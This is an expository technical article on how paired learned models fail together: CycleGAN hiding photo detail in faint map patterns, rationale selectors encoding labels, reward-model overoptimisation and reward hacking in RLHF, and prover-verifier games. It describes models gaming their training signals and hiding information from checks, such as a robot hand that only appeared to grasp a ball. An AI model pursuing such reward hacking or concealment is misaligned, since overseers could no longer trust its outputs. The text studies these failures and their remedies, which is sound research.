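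L = E[‖G(F(x)) − x‖₁] + E[‖F(G(y)) − y‖₁]

The double bars mean the sum of absolute differences between pixels. The left-hand term takes a photograph to a map and back, and the right-hand term takes a map to a photograph and back. The generators minimise their two GAN losses plus ten times L.

Each generator is trained against its discriminator, as in any GAN, but both generators are trained to lower the same L, so anything F puts into a map that helps G rebuild the photograph benefits both. The hope was that G could rebuild the photograph only if the map showed the right streets and buildings in the right places.

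When people saw a real map next to a generated one, they mistook the generated one for the real one in 23 per cent of trials, compared with less than 3 per cent for the other unpaired methods. Zhu and colleagues noticed that the reconstructed photographs were often close to the originals, even though a photograph contains far more detail than a map.

### A photograph inside a map

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, investigated where that detail came from. They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then gave it new photographs. One showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was solid grey in the generated map, yet the photo generator restored the dots exactly. Something similar happened with nearly every photograph they tried.

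The photo generator receives only the map, so the map had to contain the information about the dots. When Chu and colleagues amplified the map's local contrast, they found a fine pattern in its plain areas that was absent from a real map. They then added random noise to the generated maps and measured how much the reconstructions changed, averaged over 50 photographs. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, had nearly the maximum effect. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. But noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had little effect, although it altered the broad areas of colour that people see as the map. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the faint pattern.

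The researchers also made two copies of a photograph of a grass field, each with a tree added in a different place, and recorded how each tree changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, the photo generator drew both trees. Adding the same change to a map of a different scene did not reliably produce a tree, so the hidden code depends on the rest of the image.

Even a small pattern of this kind can store the positions of dozens of dots. Suppose a grey roof covers 10 × 10 pixels, and each pixel can shift by up to three brightness levels either way. Each pixel then has seven possible values, so the roof has 7¹⁰⁰ possible patterns and can store about 280 bits. Recording the position of one dot takes fewer than 7 bits, so the roof can store the positions of 40 dots.

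All the losses are low in this state, but none of them measures whether the visible map is right. The hidden pattern keeps the reconstruction loss low, and the discriminator penalises the pattern only weakly. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) explain in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* that the pattern is hard to detect because the discriminator never receives a real and a generated version of the same scene to compare. In their example from the video game GTA V, CycleGAN had to colour each object by type. It coloured a car as part building and part tree, but still reconstructed the car perfectly.

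Longer training doesn't solve this. Many photographs fit the same map but differ in details such as roof colour or the position of trees, so the visible map alone can never bring the reconstruction loss to zero. Chu and colleagues found that a tiny change to almost any map could make the photo generator produce a photograph of their choosing. The change needed became smaller as training went on, which means the photo generator was becoming more sensitive to hidden signals. The fault is in the game itself, because either generator would raise its own loss by changing alone, whether the map generator dropped the pattern or the photo generator stopped using it.

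### Removing the hidden signal

Bashkirova and colleagues tried two remedies. One adds random noise to the translated image before the other generator reconstructs the original, which masks a faint signal. The other adds a "guess" discriminator that receives an original image and its reconstruction in random order and learns to tell which is which. They measured how much the reconstruction relied on hidden information by replacing every pixel of the translated image with the nearest colour that a real map uses and recording how much worse the reconstruction became. Accuracy is the share of pixels with the right label, averaged over object types.

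| Method | GTA V: reliance | GTA V: accuracy | Google Maps: reliance | Google Maps: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 | 0.226 | 21.8 | 0.233 |
| CycleGAN with noise | 9.2 | 0.240 | 12.3 | 0.242 |
| CycleGAN with guess discriminator | 11.4 | 0.237 | 7.5 | 0.241 |
| pix2pix, trained on matched pairs | – | 0.404 | – | 0.301 |

Both remedies greatly reduced the hidden signal but barely improved the translation. In three of the four runs that used a remedy, Bashkirova and colleagues also lowered the weight on the reconstruction loss, which may explain part of the reduction. The Google Maps run with the noise remedy kept the original weight, and its reliance on the hidden signal still fell by more than 40 per cent.

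The small gain in accuracy makes sense, because blocking the hidden signal adds no information about which mapping is correct. Zhu and colleagues saw CycleGAN swap the labels for trees and buildings. If one generator makes this swap and the other reverses it, every loss can be low without any hidden signal. Matched pairs rule out the swap, and pix2pix, which was trained on them, did much better.

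In *StegoGAN*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) make use of the hiding, which they say people often treat as a quirk that noise or blur easily fixes. Their system gives the generators a separate, explicit channel for things that exist in only one kind of image, such as place names printed on a map, and uses noise to disrupt any signal hidden in the pixels. Because the map generator receives the names through this channel during training, there is less pressure on it to generate false ones to satisfy its discriminator.

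Reconstruction losses are still in use. *CycleDiff* (2025) combines one with several other losses in an image translator based on diffusion models. The incentive to hide information comes from the reconstruction loss, so a newer kind of image generator does not remove it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites the 2017 result as a case of a model meeting its training objective without learning the intended transformation.

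### Explanations that work as a code

Text classification has a similar problem. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained one network, here called the selector, to choose a few words from a text, and another, the predictor, to classify the text from those words alone. The selected words are meant to explain the classification. Both networks learn from whether the prediction matches the correct label, with no outside signal about whether the selected words explain it.

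Suppose the pair classifies hotel reviews. One guest writes "The bed was hard and a tap dripped all night", and another writes "The breakfast was superb and a porter carried our bags". The selector reads each review in full, works out whether it is favourable, and selects "a" for a bad review and "the" for a good one. The predictor learns this code and is always right. Both networks get the best possible score, but a person can't tell from the word "a" why the first review was classified as negative.

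Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, call this degeneration and argue that any purely cooperative selector and predictor can fall into it if the selector is good enough at guessing the label. (Verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers face a related problem.) *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that the optimal selector picks at most one feature per text if the text fully determines the label, the objective penalizes each selected feature, and there are enough features to encode the classes. Designers add this penalty to keep explanations short, but it also favors encoding the label in the choice of feature, because a code needs the fewest features.

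Yu and colleagues found that the original method tended to select colour words such as "yellow" from beer reviews about appearance. They suspected that the selector had divided the colours into a positive and a negative group. Accuracy was 76.4 per cent, against 82.3 per cent with the full text, so if this was a code, it did not generalise well to new reviews. The selected words alone don't prove that there was a code, because colour can also matter to a beer drinker.

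Their remedy, which also provides a better test, was to add a second predictor that sees only the leftover words and to train the selector to make it fail. If the selector uses a code, it leaves the informative words behind and the second predictor does well. To raise accuracy, they also built a selector that receives a guess at the label as an input, which also made a code easier to learn. Without the second predictor in training, this selector's chosen words gave 87.0 per cent accuracy, almost the same as the full text, but the leftover words gave 85.8 per cent. With the second predictor, the figures were 85.3 and 73.6 per cent. Accuracy on the leftover words was still well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the remedy weakened the code but did not force the selector to pick out all the evidence.

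*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proposed adversarial selectors. In the hotel example, one selector would take words from bad reviews to show that they are bad, while a rival would take words from good reviews to imitate that evidence. The code "a" fails because good reviews also contain "a", so the rival can copy it. The rival would struggle to find "a tap dripped all night" in a good review. This argument concerns the best strategy and does not guarantee that training will find it.

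*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) describes another approach, REAL-X, which resembles the noise remedy for CycleGAN. It randomly perturbs the selector's output so that the predictor does not overfit to patterns in the selections.

### Pairs locked into a poor selection

A selector and predictor can also get stuck without any code. Suppose each hotel review has two sentences, one about the journey and one about the stay, and early in training the selector happens to show only the first. The predictor learns to reach 70 per cent accuracy from sentences about the journey. It would reach 95 per cent if trained on sentences about the stay, but it has never seen one, so if the selector shows one, the predictor does little better than chance. The selector therefore goes back to showing the journey sentences, and the predictor never gets trained on the others.

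*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu et al., 2021) illustrates this with a game much like the tax example. The loss is 1 if both networks use the better sentence and 2 if both use the worse one. It is 10 if the selector shows the better sentence to a predictor trained on the worse one, and 20 in the reverse case. The networks are at a Nash equilibrium whenever they use the same sentence, whether it is the better or the worse one.

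Retraining the predictor after every small change to the selector would still leave the pair stuck on the worse sentence. Let p be the probability that the selector shows the better sentence. A predictor trained on the worse sentence then has an average loss of 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p, and one trained on the better sentence has an average loss of 20 − 19p. If the predictor with the lower loss is used at each p, the loss rises from 2 at p = 0 to about 7.3 at p = 2/3, then falls to 1 at p = 1. A selector that starts at p = 0 and changes in small steps therefore returns to p = 0, because moving away raises the loss. Yu and colleagues proved that with the best predictor at every point, the loss is always concave in the selector's probabilities, so it can have local minima at several extremes, where the selector always makes the same choice.

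They produced the effect on beer reviews by adding a comma or full stop to the start of each review, with the choice of mark matching the label 80 per cent of the time. The first sentence almost never discusses aroma, but the standard method, trained to explain aroma ratings, selected it in 99.9 per cent of test reviews. The overlap between the selected text and the words that people had marked was 3.4 out of 100, compared with 65.9 on unaltered reviews. Yet prediction accuracy fell only from 84.2 to 83.3 per cent, so the failure of the explanations was barely detectable from accuracy alone.

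As a remedy, Yu and colleagues added a predictor that receives the whole text, with each part weighted by the selector's probability of choosing it. The selector learns from this predictor and is penalized when the two predictors disagree. Overlap rose from 3.4 to 53.2 in the punctuation test, and from 51.0 to 58.0 on unaltered reviews about palate, where other aspects of the beer can mislead the selector. In one test, the method failed after the original predictor had first trained for 20 rounds on the wrong sentence. A version using only the weighted text failed there too, so Yu and colleagues suspected that the learning signal had faded. If so, training had stalled rather than settled into a bad equilibrium.

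These problems persist with newer language models. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) cites recent experiments in which such models selected poor explanations, and proposes another method for these models. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, found that the selector can create a misleading correlation even in clean data. In the hotel example, "a" may be equally common in good and bad reviews, but if the selector picks it more often from bad ones, the predictor learns to associate it with bad reviews. They attack the predictor to expose such correlations, then train it not to learn them. Across eight datasets, their method did better than other recent ones, and as well as or better than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

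Measuring such progress is difficult because a code can pass the tests meant to catch it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built explanations that encoded the predicted label and ran them through a metric designed to detect this. On film reviews, explanations of only ten tokens (words or parts of words) scored 83.7 per cent on the metric's accuracy measure, too high for the metric to flag them.

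## A reward model and the policy it trains

The selector and predictor in the hotel example had no outside signal about whether the selected words explained the label. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets such a signal from people, who judge the outputs directly. In the tax example, which is a case of RLHF, the actor is the policy and the supervisor is the reward model. The reward model keeps learning from people's comparisons of the policy's latest outputs.

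The reward model gives each output y a score r(y). The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores of two outputs A and B into a predicted probability that a person prefers A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Training lowers the average of −log P, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability of A is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31 if the person prefers A and 1.31 if the person prefers B.

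The policy's reward is the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, in the form that Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give:

reward = r(x, y) − λ log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy answers prompt x with y, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting policy, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times more likely gets a penalty of 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3. The average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved. The penalty keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most likely to be right.

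### Labels from the start of training only

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found a good reason to train the reward model and the policy together. They trained policies to control simulated robots and play Atari games without giving them the true reward. While each policy practised, contractors marked the better clip in pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds. The reward model was an average of several predictors, and the system mostly selected pairs on which these disagreed. The reward model kept learning from all the comparisons so far, and the policy kept learning from the reward model.

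With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, it matched or beat ordinary training in some games and did worse in others. The method also worked where nobody had written a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

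Christiano and colleagues then repeated the training using only comparisons gathered at the beginning. A program supplied the labels and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, which ruled out human error. The policies did poorly, and some behaved bizarrely. In Pong, training sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but did not score any, so the same rally repeated endlessly. Their explanation was that the policy had moved on to situations absent from the early clips, and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong mostly misses the ball, so its clips presumably contain plenty of evidence about losing points and little about winning them.

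Every label was correct, so the problem was which clips had labels. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to give feedback throughout training. In the Atari games, they also trained the reward model on clips from an untrained policy before the policy began to learn. This reduced the risk that the policy would irreversibly learn something bad from an untrained reward model. The interlocked selector and predictor in the previous section got stuck in much the same way.

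### Where true reward peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when the reward model stays fixed while a policy is optimised against it. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled pairs of answers from the starting policy, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

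They did this in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed that it also fit data up to n = 60,000.

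Both curves rise and then fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 and the gold score has risen by 0.8. For best-of-n the divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so this means choosing from about 147 answers. Choosing from more lowers the gold score, and at d = 4 the gain is zero. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d ≈ 4.5, with a gain of about 1.8, and the gain falls to zero at d ≈ 12.2.

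One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Given 10 answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Given 100, it picked an answer about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Given 30,000, it picked one about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Results for single questions are noisy, but this one illustrates that the gold model is also learned and can score answers oddly.

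Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different kinds of error. If the proxy score is the true quality plus random noise, the answer with the highest score tends to have both high quality and favourable noise, so true quality still rises, but less than the proxy score. They suggest that α reflects this effect. For true quality to fall, the proxy usually has to be wrong in a more systematic way about answers unlike those it trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps. They attribute β mostly to this kind of error, and it was smaller for larger proxies. A larger policy did not overoptimise more. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

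The KL penalty did not help much. It worked like ending training early, stopping the policy sooner but leaving the gold score at any given distance unchanged. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. Methods that train the policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods.

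### New samples need new labels

When a GAN's discriminator overrates some kind of image, training on new samples corrects it. Labeling these samples is automatic because the program knows which images came from the generator. A frozen reward model that overrates long answers isn't corrected, so the policy writes longer answers and its score rises, as scores did with Farnia and Ozdaglar's frozen discriminators. RLHF can also correct the reward model, but someone has to judge the new answers first.

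Gao and colleagues worked out how much this might help if their curve held in every round. Divide a total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The improvement over a single round is βd log k. The peak is k times as far out and k times as high. With the invented values above, four rounds would move it from d ≈ 4.5 to d ≈ 17.9 and raise the gain from 1.8 to 7.2. Retraining does not reduce the losses in α, such as those from noise. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula and expected it to fail when rounds become very short.

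According to the formula, retraining for a fixed number of rounds only delays overoptimisation, because there is always a peak and a policy that keeps moving will pass it. Retraining reduces overoptimisation if a new round begins whenever the policy has moved some short distance s. Each unit of distance then adds α − β log s, which stays positive, so there is no peak. This requires the labels to keep pace with the policy. Each new reward model must also be as accurate about the latest outputs as the first was about the early ones, which is difficult if the outputs become harder to judge.

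Wolf and colleagues ran the loop for four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. In each round they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions from the latest policy, trained a new reward model and optimised against it. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round as the proxy scores came closer to the gold scores. But the gains mostly levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every design they tested.

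Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best, possibly because this gave it more data. Wolf and colleagues also tried using only the newest comparisons, which kept the amount of data constant. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive past that point even with only the newest comparisons, so the fresh samples helped even without more data.

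Results also depended on where the policy started each round. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice, although it discards the previous round's training. When the policy continued from where it had stopped, it overoptimised again in the second round. Its outputs had lost variety, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the remaining rounds. Starting from a mixture of old and new weights helped on average but did not rescue the worst runs. A better reward model therefore can't be relied on to undo the damage an earlier one did to the policy.

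These results are less favourable than the formula predicts, but they are not a direct test of it. Most runs restarted the policy each round, and the others had already passed the peak before new labels arrived.

Adding labels without updating the samples improves the policy only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a limit on the true reward that a policy can gain from M comparisons when its KL divergence may not exceed K. Up to constant factors the limit is √min(log M, K), so moving the policy much further than log M adds risk without adding reward. They tested how the gain depends on M using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M fitted the best gold scores well, though log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy.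 If the gain is proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40 per cent. All their pairs came from a fixed policy chosen in advance. They left open how much choosing comparisons adaptively, as a loop that follows the policy does, would improve the result.

The loop may also never settle. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model performatively stable if optimising a policy against it and then retraining it on that policy's outputs gives the same reward model back. This is the counterpart of a Nash equilibrium in the tax example. Repeated retraining provably converges to such a point if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning can break this condition, because a slight change in scores may make a very different answer score highest. A stable reward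 model also need not be a good one, since a reward model that scores answers by polish, paired with a policy that gives showy answers, would be stable too.

### Updating both models in the same run

Some newer methods update the reward model during reinforcement learning instead of between rounds. *Cooper* (2025) does this and reports less reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward. It relies on rule-based checks that are rarely wrong when they accept an answer, so the reward model keeps receiving information about correctness that comes from neither model.

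*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also keeps the reward model up to date with the policy, but without external feedback. It trains the reward model on synthetic preference pairs built from the changing policy's outputs. It reports better results from reducing the mismatch between the two models, which is plausible while the policy is improving. If the policy has started to drift, though, the synthetic preferences can drift with it. Repeated training against a verifier's score alone carries a similar risk. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that updating the evaluator alongside the policy reduces the mismatch, but warns that the two may "converge on a newly obfuscated equilibrium of reward hacking".

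Other work treats the pair as leader and follower. According to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), STA-RLHF makes the language model the leader and the reward model the follower, and uses nested optimisation to look for a Stackelberg equilibrium. A related method, SPAC, keeps these roles but updates both models at a similar pace. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) argues that iterative RLHF already approximates a leader-follower game if the reward model trains nearly to convergence between policy updates. The policy's outputs determine what the reward model learns next, and a policy acting as leader takes this into account.

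Whether that is good depends on the labels. A policy that looks ahead gains nothing from an error that the next labels will correct, because its payoff comes from the retrained reward model. It still gains from any error that survives relabelling. It could also influence what the reward model can learn, for instance by no longer writing the careful answers that would make the tax rule worth checking. Ordinary RLHF doesn't optimize for this, since each policy update treats the current scores as fixed, but it can still produce the same behavior.

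*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same terms for a different game, in which both players are policies. The leader gives an answer, the follower sees it and tries to improve on it, and the leader learns to give answers that remain strong after the follower's attempt.

### When the raters share the error

All of this assumes that the new labels are right. Suppose the raters in the tax example can't check the rule and prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one 70 per cent of the time. The reward model has the lowest loss when it scores the wrong answer higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The standard error of the 70 per cent estimate is 4.6 percentage points with 100 such comparisons and about 0.5 with 10,000. More labels therefore estimate the wrong preference more precisely, and a larger reward model would only reproduce it more closely. The policy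 moves towards confident wrong answers, which the same raters then approve of again.

The simulated studies can't detect this, because they define the gold model's judgement as the truth. When the gap between proxy and gold closes, the reward model has learned to agree with whoever supplies the labels. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The same people would have approved of new videos of the hand too, as long as the camera angle still made it appear to grasp the ball.

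The Atari experiments include a milder case, in the game Qbert. The policy eventually did almost as well as ordinary training when the labels came from the true score, but never learned to beat the first level when they came from humans. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game were confusing and hard to judge. Other explanations are possible, such as contractors labelling at uneven rates, but the loop was the same except for the source of the labels.

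RLHF thus depends on the assumption, stated by Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, that for many of the tasks that matter, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They acknowledge that this can fail, for instance with yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer may be as hard as finding it, and suggest asking for an explanation as well. For tasks too complex for people to evaluate unaided, they propose that agents already trained in this way help people evaluate the next one. This adds information only if the helper notices things that the raters miss. If the same raters trained the helper to make confident claims about tax rules, it may well recommend the same answers they would have chosen without it.

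## Prover and verifier: how the order of play changes the equilibria

Raters who can't check a tax answer on their own may be able to check one that comes with the right evidence, such as the wording of the rule and where to find it. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model (the prover, or actor) learns to supply evidence, and a weaker model (the verifier, or supervisor) learns what evidence to accept. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that the outcome depends on which model commits to a strategy first and on whether the verifier commits before it knows the problem.

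### The game and a small example

Both players receive a question whose answer is yes or no, and the prover sends the verifier one message about it. The verifier's loss is −log of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The prover's loss is −log of the probability the verifier gives to "yes", whatever the correct answer is. The players therefore have the same loss when the correct answer is yes and opposing losses when it is no.

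A good verifier doesn't need to trust the prover, because it is complete and sound. Complete means that some prover can get it to answer "yes" whenever that is correct, and sound means that no prover can get it to answer "yes" when the correct answer is "no".

Suppose an employee files many expense claims, half of them valid, and a clerk decides each one. The employee wants every claim approved, and the clerk wants to approve only the valid ones. Any claim can come with a letter, but only a valid claim can come with a receipt, because nobody can forge one. "Approve a claim only if it has a receipt" is a complete and sound rule. This example resembles the binary erasure channel, a task that Anil and colleagues analysed. In that task, the prover has one message it can send only when the answer is yes, one it can send only when the answer is no, and others it can always send.

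### Eight orders of play

A player moves by choosing a strategy, which for a neural network means choosing its weights. The prover and verifier can move at the same time or one after the other, and the problem, along with its correct answer, can appear before, between or after their moves. This gives eight possible orders.

| Order | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
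| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | – |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | – |
| Prover and verifier together, problem | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, problem, verifier | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, prover, verifier | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, verifier, prover | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, prover and verifier together | No | Trivial verifier |

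In four of these orders, the verifier knows the problem and its answer before choosing a strategy. A clerk who already knows whether the claim on the desk is valid can adopt the rule "approve everything" or "reject everything" to match. The clerk's loss on that claim is zero, but the rule doesn't involve looking for a receipt and would be no use for the next claim. Anil and colleagues call this the trivial verifier. Similarly, if an engineer retuned a verifier's weights for each labelled problem, the verifier would always be right without learning to check anything.

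If the employee commits first and the clerk responds, the employee does best by attaching no receipts. The clerk then has only the letters, can't tell valid claims from invalid ones, and gives each a 50 per cent chance of being valid, so the employee's average loss is log 2, or 0.69. If the employee attaches receipts to half the valid claims, the clerk approves those and gives the rest a one in three chance, which raises the average loss to 0.82. If every valid claim has a receipt, the clerk rejects all the others with certainty, and the employee's loss is infinite.

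Anil and colleagues named this failure flood-the-zone, after the political tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people can't tell what is true. It depends on the prover's loss being logarithmic, which penalizes certain rejection very heavily. If the employee cared only about the average chance of approval, receipts would make no difference, because that average is 50 per cent in all three cases.

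If both players choose at once, the game has a good Nash equilibrium, in which the employee attaches a receipt to every valid claim and the clerk insists on one. It also has a bad equilibrium, in which the employee never attaches receipts and the clerk gives every claim a 50 per cent chance without looking for a receipt. An employee who started attaching receipts would gain nothing, because the clerk ignores them, and a clerk who started looking for receipts wouldn't find any. This is the coordination problem, as in the bad equilibrium of the tax example.

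Gradual training can escape the bad equilibrium if receipts occasionally appear. Suppose a tenth of the valid claims have one. The clerk learns that a claim with a receipt is always valid, while a claim with only a letter is valid 47 per cent of the time, so the employee gains by attaching more receipts. Once half the valid claims have receipts, a claim with only a letter is valid 33 per cent of the time, and at nine tenths the figure is 9 per cent. Anil and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the erasure-channel task reaches the good protocol if every message has some probability at the start and the verifier learns much faster than the prover. They also added a small term that keeps the verifier's probabilities from reaching 0 or 1.

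The employee who moves first faces the same clerk but avoids receipts, anticipating that receipts on some claims will make the clerk more suspicious of the others. If each of the prover's updates treats the verifier's current rule as fixed, it ignores this effect, and a receipt scores better than a letter. Anil and colleagues proved that a prover whose updates account for the effect ends up sending only uninformative messages. Training the verifier almost to its best response before each prover update is therefore not enough to cause flood-the-zone, because the prover's updates must also anticipate that response.

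### Why the verifier should commit first

When the verifier moves first and the problem appears later, every equilibrium is complete and sound if a complete and sound rule exists. To see why, suppose the clerk announces that only claims with receipts will be approved. The employee's best response is to attach a receipt to every valid claim, and no letter can get an invalid one approved. The clerk therefore makes no mistakes and has zero loss, and no other rule can do better.

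Suppose the clerk announces a rule that isn't sound, so that some invalid claim has a chance of approval if the letter contains the right words. The employee's best response is to use those words, which raises the clerk's loss above zero. The loss is also above zero if the rule isn't complete, because the employee can't get some valid claim approved with certainty, whatever they send. The clerk could have had a loss of zero by announcing the receipt rule, so neither of these rules can be part of an equilibrium. The coordination problem also disappears, since the clerk doesn't have to wait for receipts to appear before asking for them.

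The proof assumes that the verifier can represent a perfect rule, that the prover finds every weakness in an imperfect one, and that every possible problem counts towards the verifier's loss. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) argues that the guarantee can fail once the verifier has to accept some risk of error. Computer scientists normally require a proof system to limit the error on every problem, but the verifier in the 2021 game minimises its average loss.

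Suppose one rule is right 90 per cent of the time about every claim, and a second is always right except on two claims, one valid and one invalid, which it gets wrong 99 per cent of the time. If each of those two claims turns up once in a thousand, the average loss is about 0.11 for the first rule and 0.01 for the second. A verifier that minimises its average loss will choose the second rule, even though a prover who knows which claims it gets wrong can get the invalid one accepted almost every time.

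Hammond and Adam-Day restore the guarantee by making the verifier minimise its worst-case loss across problems instead of its average loss, and by letting it ask questions. With these changes, a prover and verifier form a valid proof system if and only if they are at an approximate equilibrium of the verifier-first game. However, the worst-case loss is hard to minimise when training covers only a sample of problems.

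In Hammond and Adam-Day's experiments, letting the verifier ask questions helped more on some tasks than on others. On one task, the verifier had to decide whether two small graphs had the same structure. With questions, it learned to recognise matching pairs almost perfectly, while a version with a single message from the prover didn't improve. A verifier can solve this task by picking a point in one graph and asking the prover for its counterpart in the other. Hammond and Adam-Day then used GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier to decide whether Python programs met their specifications. Every version of the game beat a verifier trained alone, and those with questions did best, improving accuracy by about 11 per cent. A different training scheme later made the lone verifier much more accurate, so part of this gain may be due to a weak baseline.

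*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) analyses a simplified relative of the prover-verifier game in which the model that judges the evidence moves first. That model's threshold for accepting evidence depends largely on a "sneaky" searcher. Which player should move first depends on the game, though, and in the debate design in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the prover does.

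### Testing a frozen verifier

Updates for a verifier that anticipates the prover's response often take a lot of computation, so in their experiments Anil and colleagues let the two networks take turns updating, as in a GAN, and looked for a Nash equilibrium. Every verifier-first equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria are bad, so they needed a way to tell which kind training had found.

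High accuracy during training doesn't guarantee a reliable verifier. Suppose the employee happens to write long letters for invalid claims and short ones for valid claims. A clerk who approves only short letters is always right until the employee starts writing short letters for everything. Anil and colleagues call such a giveaway the prover's "tell".

Anil and colleagues tested the verifier by freezing it and strengthening the prover in two ways. They trained the prover further against the frozen verifier, and they used a powerful optimiser to search directly for the most convincing message for each problem. Freezing the verifier makes it a leader that has already committed, and further training brings the prover closer to its best response. If the stronger prover can get false cases accepted, the verifier should have committed to a different rule, so the pair was not at a verifier-first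 equilibrium. A verifier that passes may still have weaknesses that neither search found.

All six of Farnia and Ozdaglar's GANs failed a test of this kind. This failure matters less for a GAN, because most users need only the generator after training. A verifier still has to work after training, possibly with provers stronger than any it was trained with.

On the erasure-channel task, where the prover could choose from 16 messages, Anil and colleagues compared the game with cooperative training, in which the prover also aimed for the correct answer. Frozen verifiers from both kinds of training still accepted all the genuine cases. Against both attacks, verifiers trained in the game scored 1.0 for precision, while those trained cooperatively scored 0.0. Precision is the share of accepted cases that are genuine, so it can't be zero for a verifier that accepts every genuine case. Anil and colleagues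 also call the figure specificity, the share of false cases rejected, which is probably what they measured. If so, the cooperatively trained verifiers accepted every false case.

In the image task, each 10 × 10 pixel picture contained a small plus sign, either red or blue. The prover always argued for blue. The verifier could look at only part of the picture and relied on the prover to tell it where. In the game, the prover learned to send the position of the blue plus if there was one. If there wasn't, it sent the position of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier rejected it. The frozen verifier scored 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against directly optimised messages, while the cooperative verifier scored 0.0 against both.

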